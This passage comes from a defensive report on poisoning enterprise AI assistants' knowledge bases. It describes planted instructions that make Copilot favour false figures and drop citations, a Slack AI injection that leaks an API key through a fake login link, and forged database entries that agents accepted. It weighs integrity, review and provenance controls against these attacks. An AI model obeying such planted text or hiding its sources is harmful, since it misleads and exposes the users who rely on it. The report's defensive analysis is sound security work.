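The fourth and fifth attacks depend on the index keeping a document's text for a short time after someone deletes the file. *ConfusedPilot* (Mandy, 2024), an account of the research for Symmetry Systems, lists this persistence among the key findings.

The gap was small, however. When Eve removed the false figures from her report but kept the file, Copilot kept repeating them for about 74 seconds. When she deleted the whole file, it stopped after about 42 seconds, and it couldn't write a new document from the deleted one at all. To exploit this gap, Eve would have to delete her report just before Bob asked his question. The fifth attack is more practical because the insider asks the question herself and can choose when. After the owner of a confidential file notices the mistake and deletes it, she has up to three minutes to get Copilot to reveal the file's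 contents.

Other systems may keep old text or old permissions for longer. Microsoft says that ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini Enterprise, when they use synced connectors, apply the permissions from the last sync. If such a connector synced once a day, a page deleted in the morning could still influence answers that evening. Microsoft uses this delay as an argument for Copilot, which it says enforces permission changes immediately.

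At least one customer, however, reports that a Copilot agent kept answering from documents after access to them was removed (Zeeshan, 2025, *Copilot Agent Still Providing Responses After SharePoint Permissions Changed*). Replying on Microsoft's support forum, the company's support staff attributed this to indexing and said that permission changes can take 24 to 48 hours to take full effect. The report concerns an agent and is more than a year older than Microsoft's claim about Copilot, so both may be accurate. Microsoft's description of Copilot's index gives times for new and edited documents but not for deletions. A company that wants to know how long a withdrawn page stays in its assistant's answers will have to test this by deleting a page and repeatedly asking about its contents.

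### What Microsoft has changed since

According to Mandy, Microsoft contacted the researchers after they presented the attacks at the DEF CON security conference in August 2024. It doesn't appear to have announced a fix for these five attacks, but it has strengthened Copilot's general defences. Microsoft says it now uses classifiers, programs that look for hidden instructions at several points and block them, and has removed unnecessary ways for data to leave.

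Some older tricks have stopped working. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, by a security researcher who has attacked Copilot for years, describes a simple way to make Copilot reveal its own instructions. Copilot refused when the method was retested in spring 2026. The researcher still maintains that no fix for hidden instructions works every time, and that the remedy is to limit what an agent can do.

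Administrators have also gained more control over which text Copilot uses. One setting hides selected SharePoint sites from Copilot, so a company can keep a badly managed site out of everyone's answers. Until Microsoft fixed the setting in summer 2026, files on those sites still turned up for users who had opened them recently. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a filter for hidden instructions in incoming mail and a rule that stops Copilot from using external email. Neither of these would have affected Eve, because she put her report on the company's own drive.

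Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the five attacks on a current version of Copilot. Zenity's test is the closest, but it dates from the same month as the DEF CON talk and covers only false content in a shared file. A classifier today might well catch Eve's sentence about precedence, but her false figures would be harder to detect.

### A public post in Slack

Another case from August 2024 involved Slack AI, which answers questions from a company's chat messages. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* showed how one member of a workspace could steal a secret from another member's private channel. (PromptArmor sells a service that monitors the AI in other vendors' products.)

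The attacker creates a public channel, stays its only member and posts a message containing a hidden instruction. The victim has stored an API key (a password that programs use) in a private channel. When she asks Slack AI for the key, it retrieves both her note from the private channel and the attacker's message. It follows the instruction and shows her what looks like an error message, with a link to log in again. The link's address contains the key, so if she clicks, the attacker's server receives the key.

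Every permission check in this case worked correctly. The victim was allowed to read her own private channel, and she was allowed to read the public one because Slack lets everyone in the workspace read public channels, even those they haven't joined.

The attacker was hard to trace. Slack AI's answer cited only the victim's private channel, and the attacker's message didn't appear on the first page of search results. In a second test, in which the instruction produced an ordinary phishing link, the answer did cite the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concluded that the citations were largely a matter of chance.

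PromptArmor reported the problem on August 14. Five days later, Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient and that letting all members search and view public messages was "intended behavior". That accurately described who could read what, but the attack didn't depend on anyone reading something they shouldn't. PromptArmor published its findings on August 20, and Slack patched the flaw the same day. In a statement the next day, Slack (2024) said the attack required an existing account in the same workspace and "very limited and specific circumstances", and that it had no evidence of unauthorized access to customer data.

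A company can rely on the account requirement only if it trusts everyone who has an account. PromptArmor also thought an outsider might not need one, because Slack AI had begun reading uploaded files on August 14 and an employee could unknowingly upload a document containing a hidden instruction. PromptArmor had finished its tests by then and didn't try this.

### What an assistant adds to an insider's reach

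Eve could have emailed her false report to Bob or to the whole company. An assistant changes how many people receive her text and how easily they can trace it to her.

| | Without an assistant | With an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the text | People who open the file, find it by searching or get it by email | Also anyone allowed to open the file who asks about its subject |
| What they see | The whole document | A few sentences, often combined with other sources |
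| Whether the author is visible | Usually, on the file or the email | Usually, through a citation, but the ConfusedPilot and Slack AI tests both produced answers without one |
| What the company records | Who saved, shared or sent the file | The same, and in Copilot's case also the question and the answer |

Without an assistant, an insider has to choose between reaching many people and staying inconspicuous. An email to all 1,500 employees of the invented firm reaches everyone, but her name is at the top. A page in a forgotten folder attracts no attention, but perhaps only 20 people open it in a year. Suppose that 300 employees ask the assistant about the subject of that page, and it retrieves the page for half of them. The false text then reaches 150 people, none of whom chose to read anything by her. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have published real ones. Ordinary company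 search had already made obscure pages easier to find, so a fair estimate of the assistant's effect would count only the increase beyond that. But employees using search still have to pick a document and look at it themselves, while the assistant does both for them.

The logs are more useful for reconstructing an attack than for detecting one. Microsoft's tools let administrators see which files Copilot referred to in its answers, so an investigator who knows that an answer was wrong can trace it to the file and its author. RoyChowdhury and colleagues didn't examine whether that record is complete when an answer shows no citation. Someone also has to notice the error before the audit records expire. If a false page misleads people for eight months before anyone complains, a company on the standard plan has already lost the records of the first answers.

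Insider-risk programmes, which look for employees who may be misusing their access, could struggle to spot Eve. Microsoft's *Protect your organization’s use of AI apps and data* recommends a template that looks for risky behaviour in AI apps and a feature that tightens data protection according to how risky each user seems. Eve doesn't need to open an AI app. She saves one sales report, which is part of her job, and it is Bob's use of Copilot that gets recorded. SPARK Lab suggests tagging people as insider threats in Microsoft's software, but that presumably helps only once the company suspects someone.

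Microsoft itself doesn't rely on permissions and trust alone. Its *AI Application Security Series 1* includes a scenario in which a rogue insider uploads a fake guide to handling security incidents. It advises companies to limit write access, check the sources they take text from and require signatures on them. To detect the insider, it suggests setting alerts for unusual changes to the knowledge base and planting canary documents, which are decoy files that set off an alarm when someone opens them. A decoy should catch an employee who is snooping, but it's less clear why it would catch one who only adds a file and has no reason to open anything.

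### Careless insiders

Most wrong pages probably come from honest mistakes. Someone forgets to update a price list, or leaves the company while a draft policy is still in a shared folder. Contracts and audit logs do little to prevent these mistakes, because the threat of dismissal can't deter people who don't know they are doing anything wrong.

Defenders of existing controls have other remedies. Microsoft tells administrators to make sure every SharePoint site has a valid owner and to clean up unused sites, and it sells software that deletes old data automatically. These steps are sensible and would improve answers even at a company with no saboteurs. But they apply to whole sites and to files past a certain age, and many wrong pages are recent and have owners who believe them.

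ConfusedPilot's failed attack suggests how an assistant may handle outdated pages. These pages don't usually include a claim to override everything else, so if the assistant also finds the current version, it may present both and let the reader check the dates. If nobody has written down the correct information, or it ranks too low to be retrieved, the reader gets only the outdated page.

Assistants also give careless people new ways to add to the knowledge base. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Will Microsoft 365 Copilot Errors and Hallucinations Eventually Corrupt the Microsoft Graph?* (2024) describes Copilot naming the wrong destination folder for certain emails that an administrator removes. The writer recognized the mistake at once, but a colleague who knew less could have saved the text to a shared page, where Copilot might later use it as a source. Companies cannot stop Copilot from using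 posts in private communities, according to itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot will use private community and event content as grounding*. An employee who guesses at the parental leave rules in a chat with colleagues probably doesn't think she is writing reference material.

### The missing incidents

There seems to be no publicly documented case of an employee deliberately poisoning a company's assistant. The examples researchers cite tend to be demonstrations. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026), for instance, includes in its list of "real-world attack incidents" Zenity's test of Copilot and an attack on Google's Gemini by another security firm, Noma. In a related test, Zenity's researchers planted text in Copilot by email, and PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue of attacks, labels that test an exercise. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents has an entry, *Slack AI Vulnerability Exposes Private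 Channel Data* (2024), about a flaw that PromptArmor found and Slack patched.

The recorded attempts to plant text have come from outside the organization. In February 2026, Microsoft reported many cases of links on public websites designed to make an AI assistant remember a company as a recommended supplier. Some of the links were behind buttons offering an AI summary.

The lack of reported insider cases is weak evidence for trusting staff. Companies rarely publicize sabotage by their own employees, and sabotage of a knowledge base is easy to mistake for an ordinary error. If a manager gets a wrong sales figure from the assistant, she is likely to blame the AI or an old spreadsheet, and may never ask who wrote the page it came from.

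## The view that writing must be controlled before indexing

On this view, a company should control changes to its AI assistant's knowledge base the way software companies control changes to their products. Software companies rarely let one programmer change the version customers are using. The programmer proposes a change, a colleague reads it, automated tests run, and a separate program with its own credentials installs the result. If something breaks, the team returns to the previous version. With a knowledge base, anyone could still write drafts, but text would reach the index only from approved sources and, for the most important pages, only after a second person had read it.

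The comparison with software is weaker for testing. A faulty program often crashes, but a page with the wrong warranty period produces no error. Reviewers who know the subject therefore have to do more of the checking, and a company has a limited number of them.

### Secrecy rules and integrity rules

The theory goes back to research that the non-profit MITRE did for the US Air Force in the 1970s. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula worked out rules for a computer that holds military secrets. Every file and every program acting for a user has a security level. A program may not read a file above its own level. A second rule, the star property, stops it from copying what it has read into a less secret file. Bell explains in *Secure Computer Systems* (1974) that a program may skip the second rule only if someone has shown that it won't leak anything.

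These rules don't keep bad information out. They let a program add text to a file above its own level, which it can't read, because doing so reveals no secrets. Similarly, a stranger who emails an employee may be able to add text to a knowledge base the stranger can't read.

Biba (1977), in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*, addressed the neglected problem of integrity. He imagines a database of transport routes that many programs use for minor tasks but that military logistics depends on in an emergency. Everyone should be able to read it and almost nobody should be able to change it, but no single secrecy level achieves both. Biba therefore gave every file and program a second level, for integrity, based on how much damage tampering could do. His strict policy reverses the secrecy rules for reading and writing.

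| | Secrecy (Bell and LaPadula) | Strict integrity (Biba) |
|---|---|---|
| A program may read | Files at or below its level | Files at or above its level |
| A program may write to | Files at or above its level | Files at or below its level |
| Information can move | Only to the same level or up | Only to the same level or down |

Let *i*(*p*) be the integrity level of a program *p* and *i*(*f*) that of a file *f*. The program may read the file only if *i*(*p*) ≤ *i*(*f*), and write to it only if *i*(*f*) ≤ *i*(*p*). If *p* copies text from file A to file B, then *i*(B) ≤ *i*(*p*) ≤ *i*(A), so B cannot rank higher than A. The same holds for each further copy, so no chain of copies can carry text to a higher level. If a company ranks the accounts mailbox below the payment spreadsheet, no program can copy new bank details from the mailbox to the spreadsheet. This protection depends on people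 assigning the right levels.

Ordinary file permissions offer no such guarantee. Biba distinguishes direct sabotage, such as an outsider changing a spreadsheet, from indirect sabotage, such as a trusted clerk pasting in an outsider's figures. A list of permitted editors can prevent the first but not the second. Biba also noticed that anyone who can change a folder can give other people access to the files in it. He concluded that such lists give only limited protection where users come and go quickly and share a lot of data, as they do in many companies that now use AI assistants.

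Under the strict policy, however, an assistant whose level is high enough to update supplier records could not read a stranger's email at all. Biba therefore described looser policies. Under the low-water mark policy, a program may read anything, but its level drops to that of the least trusted file it has read. After opening the email, the assistant could still summarize it but could no longer update the supplier records. Biba called this behaviour "rather disagreeable", because a program can lock itself out of files it needs and has to restart to recover. Labels that follow data through an agent are a modern use of a similar idea.

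Under Biba's ring policy, a program may read anything and keep its integrity level. The policy assumes that programs process their inputs correctly, according to Purdue University's lecture slides on Biba. A language model does not meet that assumption if David C is right that it cannot reliably separate instructions from data. Yet most assistants that read mail and update records seem to roughly follow the ring policy.

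### Separation of duties

Biba's strict rules offer no routine way to move text to a higher level of trust. For example, a supplier's genuine price list starts out untrusted, but the company may need it in the trusted library by next week. David Clark and David Wilson addressed this problem in a 1987 paper on commercial security that used bookkeeping as its model. A report by NIST, the US standards agency, on a workshop held that October summarizes their proposal as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail.

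A well-formed transaction is a procedure that can change data only in approved ways, as when an accounting program rejects an entry that doesn't balance. Untrusted input must pass through such a procedure, which either turns it into valid data or rejects it. Separation of duties means dividing a task so that nobody can complete it alone. In purchasing, one employee orders the goods, another records their arrival and a third authorizes the payment. Clark and Wilson also wanted to stop whoever certifies a procedure from running it. In a knowledge base, that rule would prevent the engineer who approves the indexing program from feeding documents into it. Two employees who conspire can still defeat separation of duties.

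The roles can change from one transaction to the next. Nash and Poland, of the British firm Gamma Secure Systems, replied to Clark and Wilson with a case from commercial practice where they do, and argued that companies can implement this efficiently. A clerk might prepare one payment and approve a colleague's, but never approve her own. Two editors could likewise run a small policy library by reviewing each other's pages. Nash and Poland also describe a widely used product for protecting financial transactions that separates duties sensibly but doesn't meet Clark and Wilson's detailed rules, so a company can probably adopt the principle without following those rules exactly.

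### Controls on the way to the index

The first control is an allow-list of the sources that connectors may copy. Someone approves each new source and answers for it afterwards. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* gives similar advice, telling companies to accept data only from trusted and verified sources. (OWASP is a non-profit community that publishes widely used lists of software security risks.)

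Next, the company splits publishing into three roles. An author writes the page, a reviewer approves it, and an index operator, who cannot edit the page, runs the program that adds it to the index. Eve, the saleswoman in the ConfusedPilot test, would have needed a colleague to approve her false report before Copilot could retrieve it, and that colleague might well have asked why it contradicted Alice's.

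Documents from outside wait in quarantine, a store that the assistant cannot search. The reviewer needs to see the same text as the assistant would, because a hidden instruction like the one in David C's CV example may be white text on a white background. OWASP recommends text extraction software that ignores formatting and detects hidden content.

The company can then keep separate indexes for different levels of trust, perhaps one for the reviewed library, one for staff files and one for tickets and mail. *OWASP LLM Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, by the security vendor Indusface, warns that mixing external, internal and user-written content in one index gives attackers more openings. But separate indexes achieve little if the assistant searches all of them and merges the results into one prompt. By the reasoning of Biba's low-water mark, an answer deserves no more trust than the least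 trusted chunk used to produce it. For questions about payments, the assistant should therefore search only the reviewed index and tell the user if it finds nothing there.

Controls before indexing don't help if people can write to the vector database directly. Only the indexing program should have a key that permits writing, and the assistant should search with a read-only key. Signatures and hash lists can help reveal later changes to approved text.

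Some bad pages will still get through, so the company also needs alerts and a way to undo changes. An alert about a changed page is most useful to the page's owner, who may know immediately that the notice period has never been 90 days. Undoing a change means restoring the earlier document and rebuilding its chunks and embeddings, or the bad copy stays in the index.

### A supplier's new bank details

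The invented firm with 1,500 staff buys its cartons from one supplier. On Monday the accounts mailbox receives an email with a forged letter attached, claiming that the supplier has changed banks and giving a new account number. A busy clerk saves the letter in the shared supplier folder, which also contains the supplier's old details. On Thursday a colleague preparing a £40,000 payment asks the assistant which account to use.

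| Stage | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | The assistant can retrieve the letter once software has indexed it | The letter goes into quarantine |
| Filing | The clerk saves the letter, and the file history names her as its source | The clerk submits a request to change the supplier's record |
| Review | None | A second employee phones the supplier on the number already in its record, and the supplier denies the change |
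| Index | Contains the old details and the forged letter | Contains only the old details |
| Answer on Thursday | The forger's account, with a link to the clerk's file | The supplier's real account, with a link to the approved record |
| Afterwards | The firm learns of the fraud when the supplier asks for its money | The firm rejects the request and warns its staff |

Without controls, the assistant might mention both accounts, as Copilot did with the two sales reports in ConfusedPilot's failed attack. But a letter about a change of bank naturally states that it replaces the earlier details, and a similar statement made Copilot ignore Alice's report.

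The phone call provides most of the protection in the right-hand column. A reviewer who read only the letter would find nothing wrong with it, because suppliers do change banks. The approval process ensures that somebody calls before the account number reaches the index.

A second signature on large payments, the control that sceptics of AI-specific measures rely on, may not catch the forged letter. If the second signatory checks the account number by asking the same assistant, both employees are relying on that letter.

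If the letter had been genuine, the controls would have caused some trouble, because the assistant would have kept giving out the old account until the review was over. But since a payment to a closed account usually comes back and a payment to a thief often doesn't, a two-day delay is reasonable for checking bank details. It would not be reasonable for a notice that the office is closed because of snow.

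### What official guidance and research cover

OWASP's 2025 entry on vector and embedding weaknesses supports much of this view. It lists insiders among the possible sources of poisoned data, and recommends validating documents before adding them and auditing the knowledge base regularly. However, its advice on access control is mainly about keeping one group from seeing another's data. It also recommends logs that nobody can alter, but only of what the system retrieves, so a company that wants to know who changed a page also needs to log writes.

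OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its list of LLM security risks on August 3. SC Media's *OWASP Updates Top 10 Security Risks for LLM Applications* reports that vector and embedding weaknesses fell from eighth place to ninth and data and model poisoning from fourth to fifth, while prompt injection stayed first. According to Cyber Security News, the new edition recommends strict access checks on vector databases and RAG pipelines before software creates the embeddings. That is the right time to control who can write to the knowledge base, although the heading, "Authorize Before Retrieval", suggests that OWASP was at least as concerned with who can read from it.

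In December 2025, OWASP (2025) released a separate list for agents, which treats the poisoning of an agent's memory and context as its own risk. Cyber Security News reports that in the 2026 edition OWASP tells teams to use both lists once a model has tools, lasting memory and the power to act. The security vendor Invicti explains in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* that memory needs the same care as documents because an instruction planted in either affects every later session that reads it.

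Government guidance is more general. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and several partner agencies published advice on securing the data that AI systems learn from and use. It recommends using reliable sources, controlling access and digitally signing changes to data. NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, includes separation of duties and control over changes, but it covers all kinds of information systems, so a company has to work out how to apply those controls to a wiki that an AI assistant reads.

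Vendors tend to focus on who can read the data. Okta, which sells identity software, says in *How to Secure RAG Workflows* that the biggest risk is an agent returning data the user isn't entitled to see. It lists seven steps for securing RAG and gives source validation one sentence, in the first step. It considers protection of the data itself already well covered.

However, Xu and colleagues counted 42 attack papers and only four defence papers at the knowledge-base layer up to the end of April 2026. Another 19 defence papers deal mainly with read access and confidentiality. Two of the four, *D-RAG* and *Proof-Carrying Answers*, deal with recording where text comes from, though *D-RAG* also controls access. The other two, *RAG-Forensics* and *Who Taught the Lie?*, trace a bad answer back to the passages responsible. None of the four focuses on editors and reviewers, so there is very little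 published evidence on how often human reviewers catch planted text.

The exact ratio is weak evidence because experts chose most of the survey's 135 papers from 552 that met its criteria, and a different choice could have changed the numbers. Researchers may also find approval procedures too ordinary to write papers about. Xu and colleagues argue more persuasively for acting early when they observe in the survey that planted text increasingly reads like a normal document and fits in with the rest of the corpus, while many of the later defences look for text that stands out.

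### The cost of review

Reviewing every file a company saves would take too much time, but reviewing changes to the policy library is manageable. If each of the firm's 1,500 employees saves four files a day and a reviewer spends two minutes on each, the firm needs 200 hours of reviewing a day, or 25 full-time reviewers. Ten changes a day to the policy library, at fifteen minutes each, would take two and a half hours, which the eight editors could share. An editor could publish an urgent notice at once and have a colleague check it the same day, since the firm can roll the page back.

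A realistic version of this view therefore covers only the library and a few critical records. That disappoints employees who want the assistant to search everything, including last week's messages from a client. The firm can let them search the unreviewed indexes too and label the answers, but the label doesn't make those answers any harder to poison. A single request can also need both reviewed and unreviewed sources. An employee who asks the assistant to prepare the carton payment and mention anything the supplier wrote recently needs both the approved record and the mailbox.

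Reviewers also miss things. Biba defined integrity as keeping to a standard, whatever the quality of that standard, and left it to somebody outside the system to establish that a program was sound to begin with. An approved page can likewise be wrong from the start. Programmers make reviewing easier by looking only at the lines that have changed, and an editor who did the same would notice a deadline change from 60 days to 90. But she would still need another source, such as the finance director or a signed contract, to know which number is right. Many everyday facts have no such source, so her approval mainly records that a second person accepted the change.

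Email is the hardest case, because nobody can approve every message before the recipient's assistant reads it. Defenders of this view would keep mail out of the shared indexes, so that a stranger's text reaches only the recipients until an employee asks to promote it to a shared index. That protects most of the invented firm, but not the 12 people in accounts, who pay the invoices. The firm could stop their assistant from using external email, but that would remove one of the main reasons for having it. Otherwise it has to accept that unreviewed text will reach the model, and rely on screening that text or limiting what the assistant can do after reading it.

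## The view that every passage needs a verified origin

On this view, every passage in the knowledge base should have a record of where it came from, called its provenance, and the assistant should use that record when choosing what to retrieve. Software can record an email's origin even when nobody has reviewed the email. A supplier's message could then stay in the index but carry less weight than the finance department's policy.

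In the earlier example of the expense deadline, a false note outranked the finance policy. Suppose the software adds 0.2 to the score of any chunk from an approved source, and that the policy, the help page and the managers' guide all qualify. Their scores become 0.91, 0.98 and 0.94, and the note, still at 0.83, drops to fourth. A stricter company could exclude unapproved sources from answers about money. If the note had already misled someone, the company could use the record to find the account that saved it and check what else that account had written.

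### What a useful record holds

The table shows a record for one chunk of an invented finance policy, and how a system can lose each part.

| Part | Example | Use | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Finance policy, version 7, section 3 | Finding the original | The chunk keeps the file's name but not its version |
| Author | The finance director's account | Deciding how much weight the text deserves | A colleague saves a copy and becomes its author |
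| Route | Policy library, then nightly sync | Telling library pages from email attachments | The index stores only the last step |
| Times | Written 3 March, approved 5 March, indexed 6 March | Finding which version was current when an answer went wrong | The sync date replaces the earlier ones |
| Approver | The head of payroll | Knowing who checked it | The approval stays in the publishing system |
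| Content hash | A short code computed from the text | Detecting changes | The hash covers the whole file, and the chunk is only part of it |

Synced connectors can lose several of these at once. Microsoft's connectors, for example, index an approver's name only if someone includes it in the metadata.

The hash of a PDF can't be used to verify a chunk of text extracted from it, because the chunk has a different hash. The indexing program therefore has to hash each chunk and store the result with the document's hash and the chunk's position. Text that combines several sources is even harder to verify, since a summary of ten emails has ten origins.

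### Hashes, signatures and logs

A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, while changing 60 days to 90 in the file gives a completely different one. With a sound hash function, nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash. But anyone who can replace both the file and the stored hash can still change the file undetected.

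A digital signature prevents this by tying the hash to a person or organization. The publisher keeps a private key secret and makes a public key available to anyone. Her software computes the file's hash and uses the private key to produce a signature from it. The recipient's software computes the hash again and uses the public key to check it against the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed the file or signed it with a different key.

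For a large collection, the publisher can sign a manifest, a list of approved files with their hashes. The indexing program hashes each incoming file and checks the hash against the list. *Signed but Steerable* describes a more elaborate version for devices that work offline and receive their documents in signed packages. Someone with an ordinary key may add passages, but replacing or deleting one takes signatures from a set number of editors. Version numbers stop an attacker from passing off an old package as new. In tests, these checks together rejected all 12 attacks on the structure of an update.

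The company also needs a history that nobody can change undetected. An append-only log accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Each entry includes the hash of the one before it. If *r*ₙ is the *n*th record, the log stores *h*ₙ = hash(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ). If somebody alters the record for 3 March, its hash and all the later ones stop matching. An administrator who controls the log could recompute them all, so somebody else has to keep a copy of the latest hash.

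### A list of approved building rules

The best evidence for this view comes from a master's thesis on British building regulations, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026). It tested LightRAG, an open-source system that retrieves chunks in the usual way and also builds a knowledge graph, which is a network of things and the relations between them, each with a short written description. The documents were the UK government's official guidance, split into 850 chunks. The 150 test questions had answers that could be scored against the text, such as the minimum width of a stair.

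An attack counted as successful only if the answer gave the attacker's value, left out the correct one and wasn't a refusal. With five planted passages per question, a standard text attack succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions, and an attack aimed at the graph succeeded on 22. The thesis then tested three defences against the graph attack on 72 poisoned and 78 unpoisoned questions, with three runs per question.

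The first defence was a filter based on a manifest. A chunk from a listed document with a matching hash received 2 points for trust, and any other chunk received −1. The filter also used similarity and signs of unusual text. The second defence compared numbers in the graph with a table of official values. The third used a language model to check each sentence of the answer against its cited evidence, and withheld the answer if the evidence didn't support it.

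| Defence | Attack success rate | Refusals on poisoned questions | Correct on poisoned questions | Correct on unpoisoned questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Manifest filter | 2.3% | 0% | 85.7% | 92.3% |
| Check of numbers in the graph | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
| Check of the answer's evidence | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |

The manifest beat both content checks by a wide margin. Using all three defences together cut the attack success rate to zero, but the system refused about 80% of the poisoned questions and answered only 16.7% correctly. A company that looked only at the attack success rate would have chosen the wrong defence.

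The filter did well without judging whether anything was true. In one run with all the defences on, the search found about 55 planted chunks per question, and none of them reached the model. But the test favoured the filter, because the list included every genuine document and no planted ones. Its results also depended on its settings, and a version that searched the graph differently lost 32 percentage points of accuracy on clean documents.

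Some false answers still got through, and none of them cited a planted chunk. LightRAG had written its graph descriptions from every document in the index, including the unlisted ones, without recording their sources. In a later run, the prompts for two such questions contained the false claim in the graph descriptions every time and never in the chunks. The filter ran at retrieval, after LightRAG had already used the planted text to build the graph. He recommends checking documents before indexing, which should prevent this. Any other program that rewrites documents before the assistant reads them could cause a similar problem.

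### Changing a fact that has a genuine source

A provenance record that covers only how an entry was created would also miss later changes to it. *Oracle Poisoning* tested this on the software database described earlier, which AI agents reach through a shared connection. The researchers added three entries, including one for a safety function that didn't exist, and asked AI agents whether the program was protected against a common attack. Before the change, an agent answered that it couldn't confirm any protection. Afterwards, agents running on nine models accepted the false claim in all 269 completed trials.

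That figure is partly due to the question, which asked for a yes or no. When the researchers asked three of the models for a general analysis of the program's security, acceptance fell to between 3% and 55%. On the yes-or-no question, they had counted six hedged answers from one model as acceptance, and without those its rate would have been 80%. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so newer ones may behave differently.

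In another version of the attack, the researchers changed the properties of an existing entry, without adding anything, so that it appeared to have passed a security review. The entry had come from the normal indexing program, so a record of its origin made at that point would still have been accurate. Three models accepted the change in at least 97% of trials, even when they could see the entry before and after the change. Most such changes are ordinary updates, and the models treated this one the same way.

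*Oracle Poisoning* proposes signing every change and linking it to the event that caused it, such as an approved edit to the program's code, but did not test this. The shared connection would be an obstacle, because every change would be recorded under the same account. Two simpler measures look better for now. Making the connection read-only removed this route to the database, although other programs could still write to the database. Giving the agents a second tool that searched the actual code let them see that the function wasn't there, and cut acceptance to between 0% and 25% in about ten trials per model.

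### Signed text with a misleading embedding

A publisher's signature can cover a passage and its embedding without showing that the embedding matches the passage. In *Signed but Steerable*, the attacker holds a valid key or has got into the publisher's systems, so she can sign harmless text together with an embedding that misrepresents it.

The researchers tried this on a heavily compressed index of 57,638 documents. All 60 altered embeddings passed a check that allowed for compression errors, and the attacker's document ranked first for 25% of the target questions. In a second experiment, on a small computer running a 3-billion-parameter model, the check was loose enough to accept embeddings computed at lower precision. The researchers planted a note saying that the collection didn't contain the requested information. Correct answers fell from 75% to 39%, and refusals rose from 13% to 50%.

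A company can avoid the problem by discarding supplied embeddings and computing its own from the signed text. Even the small computer did this for 1,745 passages in 73 seconds. If the company must keep a compressed index made by someone else, *Signed but Steerable* suggests checking the compressed values and then overwriting them with the company's own, so that the supplier has no influence over the stored numbers.

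### Tracing a wrong answer to its passage

Provenance also helps after something has gone wrong, if the company can find the passage responsible. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGForensics, an early system for finding such passages that starts from a user's complaint. It retrieves the five passages closest to the question and has a language model judge whether each one pushes towards the wrong answer. It sets aside those that do and retrieves again until it has five that don't. If the assistant still gives the wrong answer without the suspect passages, the model itself is probably at fault.

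RAGForensics classified between 97.4% and 99.6% of passages correctly across three attacks and three collections of questions. It looks for text that produces the wrong answer, regardless of who wrote it or why, so it should be able to find honest mistakes as well as sabotage. Identifying the writer then requires a record of where the text came from.

The system did much worse against attacks designed to make an assistant refuse. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), largely the same team, found in *Who Taught the Lie?* that it missed 54% to 87% of the planted texts in four such attacks on two collections. The instructions in those texts also misled the model judging them.

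Their replacement, RAGOrigin, relies on measurements instead of a model's opinion. It first works outwards from the passages closest to the question, five at a time, to find how far down the ranking the wrong answer still appears. It then gives each passage in that range a score, the average of three measures on a common scale:

- how close its embedding is to the question's
- how well its content matches the question
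- how much it raises the probability of the wrong answer

Finally, it splits the passages into high-scoring and low-scoring groups and treats the high-scoring group as poisoned. In the main tests, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of genuine passages, missed fewer than 1% of planted ones and took about two seconds per complaint. These tests used five planted passages per question and included only cases where the attack had worked. They also assumed that someone had noticed and reported the wrong answer.

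A passage may contain one false sentence among several useful ones. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes a way to find it by hiding parts of the prompt and running the model again. Suppose an assistant says the capital of Australia is Sydney, and only one of its three passages supports that. The program hides each suspect passage in turn to see which one affects the answer most, does the same with the sentences inside it, and then narrows the text down to a short phrase. An editor can correct that phrase without deleting the rest of the page.

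This only works if the company saved the exact prompt, the answer and the position of each chunk at the time the assistant answered. Searching again a week later may return different passages, particularly if the writer has since deleted the false one.

TRACE, a method presented in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), looks for planted answers before the assistant replies, without waiting for a complaint. It searches the retrieved passages for words that strongly influence the model and recur in several passages. At its most sensitive setting, TRACE detected at least 95% of the attacks in a comparison on three models and was faster than RAGForensics. At a more balanced setting, it raised false alarms on 13% of ordinary questions. That rate rose to 39% for 17 questions on which several genuine documents agreed,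 a serious drawback for a company whose policy, help page and managers' guide should all give the same deadline. TRACE also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which companies that rent a model usually don't have.

### Passages that influence an answer without a citation

Investigators who check only the sources an answer cites could miss other passages that influenced it. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) gives an example in which a small model received ten passages and a question about whether two film directors had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited exactly the two sources it should have. The researchers then removed each passage in turn and ran the model again. Seven uncited passages counted as influential, while one of the two cited passages didn't.

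The example is weaker than it looks. The researchers set the threshold at the median score for the ten passages, so at least half were likely to count as influential regardless of the results. The average score was 0.97 out of 1, so removing almost any passage changed nearly all of the answer's wording. That may only show that a small model rewords its answer whenever its prompt changes. The researchers also left this test out of their full run of 7,405 questions, so *ProvenAI* doesn't show how common the problem is.

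It is still a good reason to log every passage in the prompt. The log should have separate lists of what the software retrieved and what the model cited, because the model can leave out a source that affected its answer.

### What products offer

Large vendors provide citations but little proof of origin. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the documentation of Amazon's Bedrock, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI in September 2026. All four could link an answer to retrieved sources, and Bedrock returns the address of each document. None offered cryptographic provenance for the documents, so a customer gets no signature or similar proof of who wrote a passage or whether anyone has changed it since.

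Ansari also points out that the model writes the citations itself. This helps explain how a planted request could suppress the citation in the ConfusedPilot attack. A list of retrieved passages that the search software displays would be harder to suppress, since it wouldn't depend on what the model writes.

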